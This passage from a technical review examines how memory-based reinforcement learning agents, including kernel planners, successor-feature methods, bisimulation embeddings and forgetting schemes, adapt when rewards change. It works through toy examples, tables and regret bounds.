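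*DeepAveragers* (Shrestha, Lee and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by subtracting a penalty from each reward, equal to a constant C times the distance to the record. With C = 4 and a distance of 1, the imaginary route is worth 0 − 4 + 4 = 0, and the planner ignores it. On Cart Pole, planning without the penalty produced extremely poor behaviour even with 100,000 stored steps.

Shrestha and colleagues' planner adapted well when they specified what had changed. In a simulated 3D room, an agent with 25,000 stored steps of random movement earned an average of 0.98 out of 1 for reaching a box. They then simulated a fault that stopped the agent from turning left. They attached a huge penalty to all left turns and solved the problem again, without new experience or training, and the agent earned 0.96 by turning only right. In another room, they raised the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.995, and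 the agent switched from going straight to the box to collecting small repeated rewards from a pillar.

Someone who knew that the left goal's reward had dropped could edit it in the same way. But the penalty does not help an agent that has to discover the drop, because it depends on how far away a record is, not how old it is.

### Storing future features instead of returns

Another way to adapt to new rewards is to store what the agent will encounter separately from how much it is worth. Emukpere, Alameda-Pineda and Reinke (2021), in *Successor Feature Neural Episodic Control*, assume that every reward is a weighted sum of *features* of the step:

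r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

In the two-corridor building, φ₁ is 1 when the agent reaches the left goal, and φ₂ is 1 when it reaches the right goal. Each is 0 otherwise. The weights w are the rewards at the two goals, which are initially (4, 2).

The memory works like that of Neural Episodic Control, but instead of a return, each record holds *successor features*, written ψ, which are the expected discounted totals of the features from that point on. The value of an action is then

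Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Going left from the start room has successor features (1, 0), because it leads to the left goal once and never to the right one. Going right has (0, 1). With weights of (4, 2), the values are 4 and 2. When the weights change to (1, 2), the values become

- left: 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1
- right: 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2

Changing one number revalues every record in the memory at once, and the agent goes right. Old records cause no problem here because they contain no rewards.

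This works perfectly only because the agent has no further choices after the start room. Successor features describe what happens under a particular policy. For example, the start room could come after a hall that also has a side door to a third goal worth 1.5. Under the old policy, going on from the hall always led to the left goal, so after the drop, going on appears to be worth 1. The agent takes the side door for 1.5, although it could earn 2 by going on and turning right. Kernel-based planning avoids this mistake by recomputing the best action in every state.

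Emukpere and colleagues reduce the problem with *generalised policy improvement*. The agent keeps the successor features of policies from earlier tasks, evaluates each policy with the new weights, and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. It finds the 2 if one of those policies led to the right goal, but otherwise the mistake remains.

Emukpere and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of four rooms with twelve objects of three types. The rewards for the three types changed every 20,000 steps, through 50 tasks, and the results were averaged over ten runs. When the agent was given the features and the new weights, it earned more reward than Neural Episodic Control and more than an agent that used successor features without episodic memory. When the agents had to learn the weights from experience, plain Neural Episodic Control did best. Emukpere and colleagues suspect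 that errors in the estimated weights and successor features added up. In *Temporally extended successor feature neural episodic control*, Zhu (2024) extended the method to repeated actions and also found that returns fell when agents had to learn the weights.

These scores are averages over each task, so they do not show how the agents behaved just after a change. The main comparison also gave the agent the new reward function, which is much more information than a few observed rewards. Without the reward function, the agent needs features that can represent the change. For example, if the left goal began to give more reward in the morning than in the evening, no fixed pair of weights could describe that change.

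The agent also has to know when a new task begins, because the published algorithm then starts a new memory and, if it has to learn the weights, sets them to small random values. In the two-corridor example, where all the new experience comes from the left corridor, this reset would make the agent wrongly go left, since the left weight would rise towards 1 while the right one stayed near 0. If the agent kept the old weights and moved them halfway towards each observed reward, the left weight would drop below 2 after two visits. Emukpere and colleagues leave detecting task changes to future work. They also tried trained embeddings, but these did not yet give good results, so the reported agents compared the original state descriptions directly.

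### Replanning over stored trajectories

In *Fast deep reinforcement learning using online adjustments from the past*, Hansen, Sprechmann and colleagues (2018) combined a deep Q-network with a small amount of planning. They called the method Ephemeral Value Adjustments because the agent uses the corrections to its value estimates briefly and does not train them into the network.

Every 20 steps, the agent searches its replay buffer for situations similar to the present one and retrieves the 50 steps that followed each of them. It then works backwards through each trajectory. For the action it took at the time, the value is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For all other actions, it uses the network's estimate. The value of each state is the highest of these numbers. The agent averages the results for nearby states and mixes them with the network's own prediction:

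Q(s, a) = (1 − λ) · Q_network(s, a) + λ · Q_memory(s, a)

Setting λ = 0 gives an ordinary deep Q-network, and performance stopped improving at about λ = 0.4. On 55 Atari games, the agent learned faster than the same network without adjustments and matched its final score after 40 million frames. The games' rewards did not change, so the results concern faster learning, not adaptation.

In the two-corridor building, the method fails for the same reason a value store does. Every trajectory through the start room predates the change and ends with a reward of 4. The newer trajectories begin in the corridor, and the agent evaluates each trajectory separately, so it never connects the old route to the new reward.

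New trips from the start room would help only slowly. Even if all the retrieved trajectories were new and gave a value of 1, the mixture would be 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 while the network's estimate stayed at 4, compared with 2 for going right. Training would have to lower the network's estimate below about 2.67 to bring the mixture below 2.

Hansen and colleagues also tried full kernel-based planning over the retrieved steps, which can find shortcuts between trajectories. It did no better on Atari and took much more computation. They argue that in nearly deterministic games it makes sense to rely on what actually followed in a trajectory, but this argument assumes that the same thing would still follow when the agent uses the memory.

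### What planning costs

Being able to connect any record with any other takes a lot of computation. In the table, N is the number of transitions in the plan and A is the number of actions.

| Method | Main calculation | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel-based reinforcement learning | Updates over the whole store | A × N² per round of updates |
| Deep Episodic Value Iteration | The same updates over a sample, plus encoding the sample | A × N² per round, for K rounds |
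| DeepAveragers | Updates using only the k nearest records | A × k × N per round, after finding the neighbours |
| Successor Feature Neural Episodic Control | One lookup per action and stored policy | No replanning, but memory grows with the number of tasks |
| Ephemeral Value Adjustments | One backward pass over retrieved trajectories | N every 20 steps |

With 10,000 records and three actions, one round of full kernel-based updates requires computing about 300 million weighted terms, and doubling the store quadruples the work. Hansen acknowledged that Deep Episodic Value Iteration scales poorly and suggested keeping only the nearest neighbours. Shrestha and colleagues did so, using five neighbours in most experiments. Running on a graphics processor, their planner solved problems with a million states in under 30 seconds. That is fast enough to replan after an occasional change, but too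 slow to replan before every move in a video game.

Barreto and colleagues instead compress the records into a model of fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of transitions. An incremental version can discard the transitions, but the agent then can't delete an outdated reward because it has no separate record of it.

With prioritized sweeping, the planner has to revise only the values of the left corridor and the start room when the reward at the left goal drops. Brea's simulations used three such updates per step. This requires the agent to save its values between decisions and correct them whenever a record changes. *GATS* (2026), a planner for language-model agents, keeps a graph of states and actions for a whole episode and reuses its predictions, value estimates and visit counts. If a reward changes during the episode, the planner has to correct both the record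 and the saved values that depend on it.

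## Analysis: what a learned measure of similarity keeps and discards

In the two-corridor building, the planner turned right at once because its encoder distinguished every place. A real encoder gives similar embeddings to some situations that differ. If the new rewards depend on a difference that the embedding has lost, the agent averages records that it should keep separate, and new experience does not correct the mistake.

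### What each kind of embedding ignores

| Source of the embedding | Situations that end up close together | What tends to get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random projection | Those with similar pixels | Small details that decide which action is best |
| Image reconstruction | Those whose images look alike overall | The same small details, crowded out by scenery |
| Training on values | Those with similar expected returns | Where the return comes from |
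| Training on rewards and transitions | Those followed by similar rewards | Differences that never affected a reward |
| Training on closeness in time | Those a few steps apart | Rewards, and sharp differences between neighbouring places |
| Language-model description | Those that a text describes in similar words | Whatever the description leaves out |

Random projection multiplies the observation by a fixed matrix of random numbers. If the result has enough dimensions, then with high probability

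(1 − ε)‖x − x′‖² ≤ ‖y − y′‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − x′‖²

where x and x′ are two observations, y and y′ are their projections, and ε is a small error. With ε = 0.1, no squared distance changes by more than 10 per cent. Rewards play no part in the projection, so a change in rewards cannot make it out of date. But it treats all pixels alike. Pritzel and colleagues found that their trained embedding had its clearest advantage in games where a few pixels determine the value of each action.

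Nishio and Yamane applied random projection to the output of a trained convolutional network instead of to raw pixels. With 32 dimensions, their agent outscored Neural Episodic Control on four of five Atari games, but with 16 it did badly. If the network gives two inputs the same output, the projection cannot separate them.

In image reconstruction, a network learns to compress an image and redraw it, so it has to keep irrelevant details such as the score on the screen. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) compared reconstruction with an embedding trained on rewards and transitions. On simulated robots with plain backgrounds, an agent that used reconstruction generally did best. When natural videos played behind the robots, the reward-based embedding did substantially better.

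Training on values removes such distractions. *Value Explicit Pretraining for Learning Transferable Representations* (2023) gives the example of a bullet close to an enemy, where the value should be the same whether the enemy is yellow or orange. Ignoring colour speeds up learning, but it is a handicap if orange enemies start to earn more reward.

How close two states are in time depends on movement, not on reward. The successor representation, a related method, counts visits to each state. Lehnert, Littman and Frank note in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (2020) that reusing it speeds up learning when a goal moves within the same maze. But like other successor features, it holds for only one policy, and it becomes out of date when transitions change. Distances in time can also help an agent decide which old data to delete.

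*Agentic Episodic Control* instead has a language model describe the situation from the observation, the task instruction and general information about the environment. A frozen text encoder turns the description into an embedding, and the agent finds the most similar record and repeats the action stored in it. In a test on 300 states from a text-based grid world, a state's nearest neighbour had the same best action more than 95 per cent of the time. A small encoder trained on 70,000 frames of the game did only slightly better than an untrained one.

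Memories from one task also helped with another. When the agent had to go to an object, it succeeded 83 per cent of the time with memories of going to objects and 75 per cent with memories of picking them up. When the memories of going to objects were stored without descriptions, it succeeded 49 per cent of the time.

But two situations that share a best action now can need different actions after a reward change. The experiments introduced new objects and drew on memories from other tasks, but did not change the reward for a familiar object. A description can reflect a new goal if the task instruction mentions it, but an unannounced drop in reward does not change the description. The memory also keeps only the highest return for each state, so it has the same difficulty with falling rewards as Model-Free Episodic Control.

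### Two rooms worth the same

Hansen argued that an encoder trained on a single task could be enough for one-shot transfer. If the rewards change but the environment stays the same, "only value aliasing would prevent transfer". *Value aliasing* means that two situations have the same embedding because their old values were equal, although their new values differ.

Suppose a red room leads to one goal and a blue room to another, each worth 2, and the only action in either room is to go on. A network trained to predict values can give both rooms the same embedding without losing accuracy, since 2 is correct for both. Then the value of the goal behind the red room drops to 0. The agent clears its memory and collects one new record from each room. The correct values are now 0 for red and 2 for blue, but because the rooms share an embedding, both records match each room equally well, and the estimate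 for each is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

However many records the agent adds, it cannot tell the rooms apart unless the network is retrained. With m new records from the red room and n from the blue one, the estimate for both rooms is 2n/(m + n). This depends on how often the agent has visited each room, but since both rooms get the same estimate, the agent can only guess between them. If it has equally many records from each, the estimate is 1, so it prefers a third door with a certain reward of 1.5, although the blue room is worth 2.

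Partly merging the two rooms also causes errors. With the inverse-distance kernel of Neural Episodic Control and one record per room, the estimates are 0.17 for red and 1.83 for blue when the embeddings are 0.1 apart. At a distance of 0.01, the estimates are 0.95 and 1.05. The agent still ranks the two rooms correctly, but it wrongly prefers the third door.

Hansen's argument is partly right. A network can merge two rooms that have equal values, but it does not have to, and it may well keep different embeddings for rooms of different colours. Deep Episodic Value Iteration also has some protection against merging because it trains on a separate prediction for each planning horizon. For example, the start room and the left corridor are both worth 4 before the change, but the start room is worth 0 over one step, so the encoder has to separate them. The red and blue rooms have equal values at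 every horizon, so the separate predictions do not force the encoder to tell them apart.

The word "only" is too strong, though. An agent with a perfect embedding still fails if old rewards outweigh new ones in its memory, or if the changed reward lies beyond its planning horizon. Values also depend on the policy. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example of two states that need different actions but have equal Q-values while the agent acts at random. If the embedding merges them at that stage, the agent cannot find the best policy, even though no reward has changed.

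*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports an experiment in which agents learned from images to reach one goal, then another nearby. With a standard type of network unit, agents pretrained on the first goal learned the second worse than agents starting from scratch. Adding well-designed extra prediction tasks to the pretraining made the transfer succeed. These agents had no episodic memory and relearned their values by training, so the experiment shows that representations learned for one goal can transfer badly, but not how often value aliasing is the cause.

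### Bisimulation metrics

Training on rewards and transitions preserves more than training on values, because it takes into account when each reward arrives. Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to next states that are themselves bisimilar. A *bisimulation metric* turns this yes-or-no condition into a distance:

d(x, y) = maxₐ [(1 − c) · |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + c · W(P(x, a), P(y, a))]

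where

- r(x, a) is the reward for action a in state x, and P(x, a) gives the probabilities of the next states;
- c, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts;
- W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where moving probability between two states costs the distance d between them.

Because d appears on both sides, the calculation starts with a guess and repeats the update until the distances converge, as in value iteration. If every action has only one possible outcome, W is the distance between the two next states.

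Checking every action is impractical in large problems, so most deep-learning methods compare only what happens under the agent's policy π:

d_π(x, y) = |r_π(x) − r_π(y)| + γ · W(P_π(x), P_π(y))

Zhang and colleagues train an encoder so that distances between its embeddings match this formula. They estimate the right-hand side from pairs of stored steps and a learned transition model.

*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) explains that the difference between the values of two states is never larger than this distance. States at distance 0 therefore have equal values, though equal values don't imply a small distance. Suppose the red room gives a reward of 2 immediately and a green room gives the same reward one step later. With a discount of 1, both have a value of 2, but the distance between them is |2 − 0| + |0 − 2| = 4, so bisimulation avoids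 this kind of aliasing.

This metric does not separate the red and blue rooms. Before the change, going on from either room earns 2 and ends the episode, so the distance between them is |2 − 2| + 0 = 0. Training on values allows a network to merge the two rooms, but training on this metric pushes it to do so. After the red goal's reward drops to 0, the correct distance is 2, but the encoder can reflect that only after further training.

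Zhang and colleagues argue that their embedding will work for new rewards that depend only on underlying factors that the old rewards depended on. An embedding trained for walking should be useful for running, because both depend on forward speed, but not for picking up objects. In their experiments, an agent using a frozen encoder trained on walking learned to stand and to run, although it had to train a new policy for each task.

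The example of the red and blue rooms shows a gap in this condition. If location counts as a single factor, it determines the reward both before and after the change, so the condition holds even though the embedding has merged two locations that now have different values. If "red or blue" counts as a separate factor, it had no effect on the old reward, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Predicting transfer therefore requires knowing which *values* of a factor the old reward distinguished, not just which factors it used.

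Lehnert and colleagues show when a reward-based embedding does transfer. Their agent moves around a grid of three rows and three columns and earns a reward for entering the right-hand column. An embedding that preserves only the best action can merge all nine cells, since moving right is always best, but it is useless once the reward moves to a different column. An embedding that predicts sequences of rewards merges only the cells within each column, and the agent can reuse it because the new task still rewards a whole column. If the new task rewarded only the top cell of a column, the merged cells would cause the same problem as the red and blue rooms. *Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explicitly assumes that states that were equivalent in the old task remain at least roughly equivalent in the new one.

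Rare rewards make the metric worse. Distances under d_π cannot exceed the largest difference in immediate reward divided by 1 − γ. Until the agent finds a goal, every reward it has seen is 0, so every distance is also 0. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this *embedding collapse*. They counter it by rewarding the agent for surprising transitions and training the encoder to preserve information about which action led from one state to the next.

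*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the observed rewards with random draws from a predicted range, which prevents total collapse by keeping the average distance above zero. But if the predictions for the red and blue rooms are the same, the draws differ as much between two visits to the red room as between the red room and the blue one, so they don't help tell the rooms apart.

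*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) corrects another flaw. Suppose an agent chooses at random between two actions. In one state the actions give rewards of 0 and 2, and in another both give 1. The usual formula compares the two states' average rewards, which are equal, so the difference is 0. The revised formula compares the states' rewards for each action and then averages those differences, which gives 1. For the red and blue rooms, both formulas give 0.

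In practice, the metric may contribute less than the theory suggests. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested five such methods on simulated control tasks in 370 configurations with various kinds of noise. An encoder trained only on the metric filtered out noise less well than one trained to predict its own next embedding. Much of the success of the best method on non-image tasks came from this kind of prediction and from normalising the embeddings. Luo and colleagues varied the noise between training and testing but kept the rewards the same, so their results don't show how well these methods adapt when a goal's reward drops.

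### Training on many reward functions

To prevent the merger, at least one training task must give the red and blue rooms different values. An accurate network can merge two rooms only if their values are equal in every training task. Three tasks can be enough to separate eight rooms that each contain a goal, if each goal has a different pattern of rewards across the tasks, such as 0, 1, 1 or 1, 0, 1. With many tasks and random rewards, two rooms are unlikely to have equal values in all of them.

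Hansen's experiments used this kind of training. The agent saw handwritten characters in place of states and switched to another randomly chosen task after every step. Each task assigned characters to states at random and rearranged the rewards. Two characters with equal values in one task could have different values in the next, so the encoder had to learn to tell characters apart. The trained encoder also worked on characters it had never seen. This is good evidence for training on varied tasks, but the experiments did not test Hansen's argument that a single task could be enough.

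Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, account for varied goals in the metric itself by comparing pairs of a state and a goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. When the target is the goal behind the red room, continuing from the red room earns 1 and continuing from the blue room earns 0, so the two rooms are no longer equivalent. They prove that the resulting representation is sufficient for any reward that depends only on the state. This includes a drop in reward at either goal, but not a reward that also depends on which action the agent used to get there.

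*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups states by outcomes and treats a reward function as a set of weights on those outcomes. If reaching the red goal and reaching the blue goal are separate outcomes, the rooms stay in separate groups even when both outcomes have a weight of 2. As with successor features, the representation cannot express a new reward that depends on anything not in the list of outcomes.

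### Inputs unlike any in memory

Even with a good embedding, the agent cannot retrieve relevant records if it has none. It still scales the weights of the records it does have so that they add up to 1. The table shows the effect under the inverse-distance kernel with two records, where the nearer has a value of 4 and the other has a value of 2.

| Distances to the records | Total weight before division | Share of each record | Estimate | Estimate with a fallback of 0 |
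|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 115 | 79% and 21% | 3.58 | 3.55 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.0125 | 80% and 20% | 3.60 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 and 1,001 | 0.000002 | 50% and 50% | 3.00 | 0.00 |

The first two estimates are almost the same, although the total weight in the second row is about 9,000 times smaller. Dividing by the total removes the only sign that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. At very large distances, the estimate approaches the plain average of the records the agent retrieves.

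One remedy is a similarity threshold. If the nearest record is too far away, the agent ignores its memory and falls back on, for example, a trained network, a cautious default or exploration. The last column of the table uses a gradual version, which adds an imaginary record with a fixed weight of 1 and a value of 0. The influence of this record grows from slight to dominant as the real records get farther away. A low fallback value makes the agent avoid unfamiliar choices, and a high one makes it try them. Hansen suggests a related way to explore, which uses the number of neighbours within a fixed distance in place of the number of past visits.

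*Agentic Episodic Control* sets no minimum similarity for retrieval. The agent uses the nearest record whenever a language model judges the situation critical, meaning that the choice of action could greatly affect the outcome. This worked better than retrieving at every step on the three tasks tested, but a critical situation can be unlike anything in memory. Distant records are not always harmful. When the target objects were new, the agent's success rate fell by at most 4 percentage points on any of the five tasks, and on one it rose from 45 to 52 per cent.

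A threshold detects only differences that the embedding preserves. The merged red and blue rooms are at distance 0, so they pass any threshold, as does a familiar room whose reward has changed.

### Old embeddings and new ones

If training continues while the agent uses its memory, the stored embeddings gradually stop matching the ones the network produces, a problem known as *embedding drift*.

Suppose the start room's old record has a value of 2, and another room's old record has a value of 4. The start room's current embedding is 0.3 away from its own record but only 0.1 away from the other room's. The inverse-distance kernel gives the correct record a weight of 11 and the wrong one 91, so the estimate is 3.78 instead of 2, even though neither record contains an error and the rewards have not changed.

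Drift can help after a reward change. If it moves the start room's old embeddings away from its current one, the outdated returns lose weight and new records outweigh them sooner. But drift can also reduce the weight of valid records, including those from parts of the building where nothing has changed, and it stops when training stops.

A frozen encoder avoids drift but cannot learn to distinguish two rooms that it encodes alike. Random projection of raw pixels also avoids drift, but Nishio and Yamane's version does not, because the network that feeds the projection keeps training.

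Deep Episodic Value Iteration avoids the problem by re-encoding its stored observations. This takes more computation than storing embeddings, but it also lets the agent recover from value aliasing. Once the retrained encoder distinguishes the red room from the blue one, the agent can re-encode its old images and assign each record to the correct room. With Neural Episodic Control, if the two rooms had the same embedding when the agent stored them, it can't tell which room an old record came from and has to visit both again.

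## Proofs: when memory-based estimates converge and how much old experience to keep

If the world stays fixed and the agent measures similarity correctly, more records should reduce its mistakes. For kernel-based reinforcement learning, there is a proof that the mistakes eventually disappear. In a changing world, extra records can also make the estimates worse, so the proofs for that case are mainly about how much to forget.

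### Convergence in a fixed world

In *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning in Average-Cost Problems*, Ormoneit and Glynn explain why planning from a given store of records always converges to a single solution. The kernel's weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they work like ordinary transition probabilities, for which value iteration converges. The solution can still be wrong, because planning converges even when the stored rewards are outdated.

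The second result, called *consistency*, is a theorem of Ormoneit and Sen that Barreto and colleagues restate. If the number of records of every action grows without limit and the kernel narrows at a suitable rate, the probability of choosing a suboptimal action falls to zero. Ormoneit and Sen point out that value estimates from neural networks do not have this property.

The theorem depends on three conditions:

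- **Smoothness.** Nearby states must have similar rewards and lead to similar places. For rewards, this means |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| ≤ c · distance(x, y) for some constant c. If c is 2 per metre, a record from 0.1 metres away can misstate the reward by at most 0.2.
- **A narrowing kernel.** If the kernel always reaches 0.1 metres, an error of up to 0.2 can remain however many records the agent collects. If the kernel narrows too fast, each average contains too few records to cancel out the noise.
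- **A fixed world.** All the records must come from the same rewards and transitions. If nine tenths of the records of the left goal always date from before its reward dropped from 4 to 1, the estimate converges to 3.7.

The original proof also assumed that the records were independent samples. An agent's records are not independent, because they come from consecutive steps and the places it visits depend on its choices. In *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Finite-Time Analysis*, Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) removed this assumption and worked out how fast an exploring agent improves.

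### Why high dimensions need so many records

An agent needs roughly 10 records to have one within about 0.1 of every point on a line of length 1. Each added dimension multiplies that number by ten, so the agent needs 100 records for a square and 10 billion for a ten-dimensional cube.

The finite-time analysis measures the consequences by *regret*, the total reward an agent misses by not following the best policy from the start. The average loss per episode shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but stays about the same if regret is *linear*.

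For T episodes and d dimensions of states and actions together, regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than about T^(2d/(2d+1)). Under this bound, halving the average loss takes 2^(2d+1) times as many episodes, which is 8 times as many in one dimension, 32 in two and about 2 million in ten. A better algorithm could need fewer, but the known lower bound for algorithms that rely only on smoothness still implies a factor of 4,096 in ten dimensions.

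These are worst cases, and the same analysis notes that kernel methods have worked well on control problems with around ten dimensions, such as scheduling HIV drugs. But later theory has not removed the problem. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (Long, Li and Wu, 2026) reduced the growth of regret with episode length from cubic to slightly more than linear, but with a finite set of actions, its guarantee depends on the number of episodes exactly as before. It also assumes that the reward function is known, whereas an agent facing changed rewards has to learn it.

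### When a network sets the distances

A trained encoder can avoid this growth. If camera images differ only in a robot's position along a hallway, an embedding with very few dimensions could be enough. Hansen concedes in a footnote that the convergence result no longer holds when a neural network adapts the kernel, although training seemed to converge in practice with well-chosen settings.

During training, the distances between records keep changing, which changes the planning problem the agent is solving. Freezing the encoder keeps the planning problem constant, so it has a single solution again. But consistency also requires rewards and transitions to be smooth in the encoder's distances. If the red room and the blue room have the same embedding but rewards that differ by 2, no constant c satisfies the smoothness condition, because the distance between the rooms is 0.

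Deep Episodic Value Iteration also violates the second condition, because its softmax weights do not concentrate on the most similar records as the store grows. Even with a perfect encoder and unlimited records, unrelated situations would still influence every estimate.

### Regret when rewards change

When the environment changes, the usual measure is *dynamic regret*, which compares the agent in each episode with the best policy for that episode. Comparing the agent with the best single policy across all episodes can hide poor adaptation. Suppose the left goal's reward alternates between 4 and 1 in equally long periods while the right goal's reward stays at 2. Always going left earns 2.5 per episode on average, more than always going right, so an agent that always goes left has no regret relative to the best single policy, even though it never adapts. Choosing the better goal in each period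 earns 3 on average, so the agent's dynamic regret averages 0.5 per episode.

### How long the memory should be

Ormoneit and Glynn faced this problem when they applied their method to the German stock market. For each test year from 1996 to 2000, they trained only on the three preceding years, though their theorem gives no reason to prefer three years to one or ten. The method earned a better risk-adjusted return than buying and holding shares in four of the five years, but did much worse in 2000.

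A short memory gives noisy estimates because it averages few records, and a long one gives outdated estimates. Suppose the left goal's average reward switches between 4 and 1 every L = 300 episodes, individual rewards vary around that average with a variance of 9, and the agent gets one new record of the goal per episode. It estimates the reward as the plain average of its last W records. Over a full period, the average squared errors are these:

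| Records kept (W) | Error from noise | Error from outdated records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.07 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 3.02 | 3.05 |

The noise error is the variance V divided by W. For a change of size D, the error from outdated records is roughly D²W/(3L), because a longer memory contains old records for more of each period. The total is smallest near

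W = √(3LV) / D

With L = 300, V = 9 and D = 3, the formula gives 30 records. If the reward changed every 1,200 episodes, an interval four times as long, the best memory length would only double, to 60 records. If individual rewards did not vary, the formula would give zero, which in practice means keeping only the latest record, as Brea suggested for deterministic worlds.

A moderate mistake in estimating L does little harm. If an agent expects the reward to change every 1,200 episodes and keeps 60 records, but the reward actually changes every 300, its total error is 0.77, about a quarter more than the minimum. An agent that assumes the reward never changes does much worse, because it keeps every record.

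### Giving old records less weight

*A Kernel-Based Approach to Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) introduces KeRNS, an algorithm whose kernel weights each record by both its distance and its age. One version ignores records older than W episodes. Another multiplies a record's weight by η, a number slightly below 1, for each episode that passes.

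In the two-corridor building, the agent previously needed 19 new records of 1 to outweigh nine old records of 4 and prefer the right corridor. With η = 0.9 and one record per episode, it needs 8.

If the agent stops visiting a place, forgetting eventually leaves it with no useful records of that place. KeRNS adds an exploration bonus that grows as the total weight of nearby records shrinks. An agent that has switched to the right corridor will therefore eventually go left again, and would notice if the left goal had recovered.

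The regret bound depends on Δ, the total amount of change. To calculate Δ, Domingues and colleagues take the largest change in any reward between consecutive episodes at each step of the episode, then add up these changes. They count changes in transitions in a similar way. With rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, the drop from 4 to 1 adds 0.75 per step. It would add the same amount if every goal in the building had dropped by 3, so the bound is no tighter when most of the environment stays the same.

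With a memory of W episodes, outdated data add regret in proportion to W × Δ, while a shorter memory increases the regret from noise. In a finite world, the best W gives a total regret of about Δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3), ignoring factors for the size of the problem. The average loss per episode is then proportional to the cube root of the rate of change, Δ/T, so it halves if that rate falls to an eighth. If change continues at a constant rate, the loss never disappears, and a known lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this.

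The guarantee for continuous worlds allows much less change. Ignoring constants, it is useful for a million episodes only if Δ is below about 370 in two dimensions and about 6 in ten. In ten dimensions, with episodes of two steps, four drops from 4 to 1 would reach that limit.

Domingues and colleagues tested a faster version on an agent moving around a disc with four reward sites, whose rewards changed every 2,000 episodes. Over 20,000 episodes, this version collected more reward than the same method without forgetting, and about as much as a competing method that was given the change times and reset its reward estimates at each one. However, they calculated η from the true interval between changes, which gave the agent an effective memory of about 160 episodes. The results are averages over only four runs.

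### Restarting at regular intervals

A simpler policy is to erase everything from time to time. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) analyses this for language-model agents that must compress past conversations into a fixed number of memory slots. Two histories can safely share a slot if the same answer is nearly best for both. The paper's method, DeMem, separates them only when the data show they need different answers.

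The main regret bound assumes fixed rewards. An appendix extends it to rewards that change at most S times, using a version of DeMem that erases its statistics and slot assignments at regular intervals. If a change falls inside an interval, the agent may mix old and new evidence until the next erasure. In the worst case, the agent chooses badly for the whole interval, so the changes add at most S times the interval length to the regret.

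With 10,000 rounds and five changes, restarting every 1,000 rounds limits the extra loss from mixed evidence to 5,000 rounds. Restarting every 100 rounds limits it to 500, but the agent has to start learning again 100 times instead of 10. Part of the loss from relearning grows with the square root of the number of restarts, so it is about three times higher. Another part, from testing each situation again, can be ten times higher. If the restarts coincide with the changes, there is no loss from mixed evidence. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* leaves restarts triggered by a detected change to future work.

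The bound includes the loss under the best possible assignment of histories to slots, but the theorem it relies on includes the loss under the assignment DeMem actually finds, which may be worse. The extension therefore does not follow from the theorem as stated. The analysis also treats each round as a separate decision that has no effect on the next situation, so it does not cover an agent that has to propagate a new reward back to earlier steps on a path.

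### A separate history for each reward and transition

Forgetting by age and restarting both discard stale records, but they also discard valid ones, such as records of the right goal, whose reward never changed. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) lets the length of the memory vary between parts of the world.

The method divides time into deployments, periods in which nothing changes. For each reward, the agent starts with the records from the current deployment and calculates a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true average. It then adds the previous deployment's records, calculates a new interval from all the data so far, and continues backwards as long as all the intervals share at least one value. The estimate is the midpoint of the range they share. The agent estimates the probabilities of each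 action's next states in the same way, then plans with the resulting model.

For illustration, suppose an interval based on n records extends 5/√n to either side of their average. (The intervals in the paper are wider, so the agent would need more evidence.) The current deployment has 25 records of each goal and the previous one 75:

| Goal | Current records only | Both deployments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
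| Left | Average 1, interval 0 to 2 | Average 3.25, interval 2.75 to 3.75 | No overlap, so the agent uses only current records |
| Right | Average 2.2, interval 1.2 to 3.2 | Average 2, interval 1.5 to 2.5 | Overlap, so the agent also uses the old records |

The agent values the left goal at 1 and the right goal at 2. Pooling all the records would have given the left goal a value of 3.25. This check may miss a small change, but then the old records are only slightly wrong, so the proof does not require large changes.

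If at most a fraction ε of the entries changes between deployments, the agent needs to keep summaries of only about 1/ε past deployments, or 50 when ε is 2 per cent. In the long run, its average loss is at most proportional to √(ε/n), where n is now the number of observations per deployment. This form of the bound holds when ε times the number of states is no more than 2. Dividing ε by four halves the bound.

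Maity and colleagues simulated a world with 50 states and four actions. When four rewards and four sets of transition probabilities changed with each deployment, separate histories reduced the loss over the last 40 deployments by 28.2 per cent compared with one shared history length. When only one of each changed, the reduction was 65.2 per cent. The loss of an agent that pooled all its experience grew as deployments accumulated. The simulation favoured separate histories because all the changes fell within fixed subsets containing 20 per cent of the state-action pairs.

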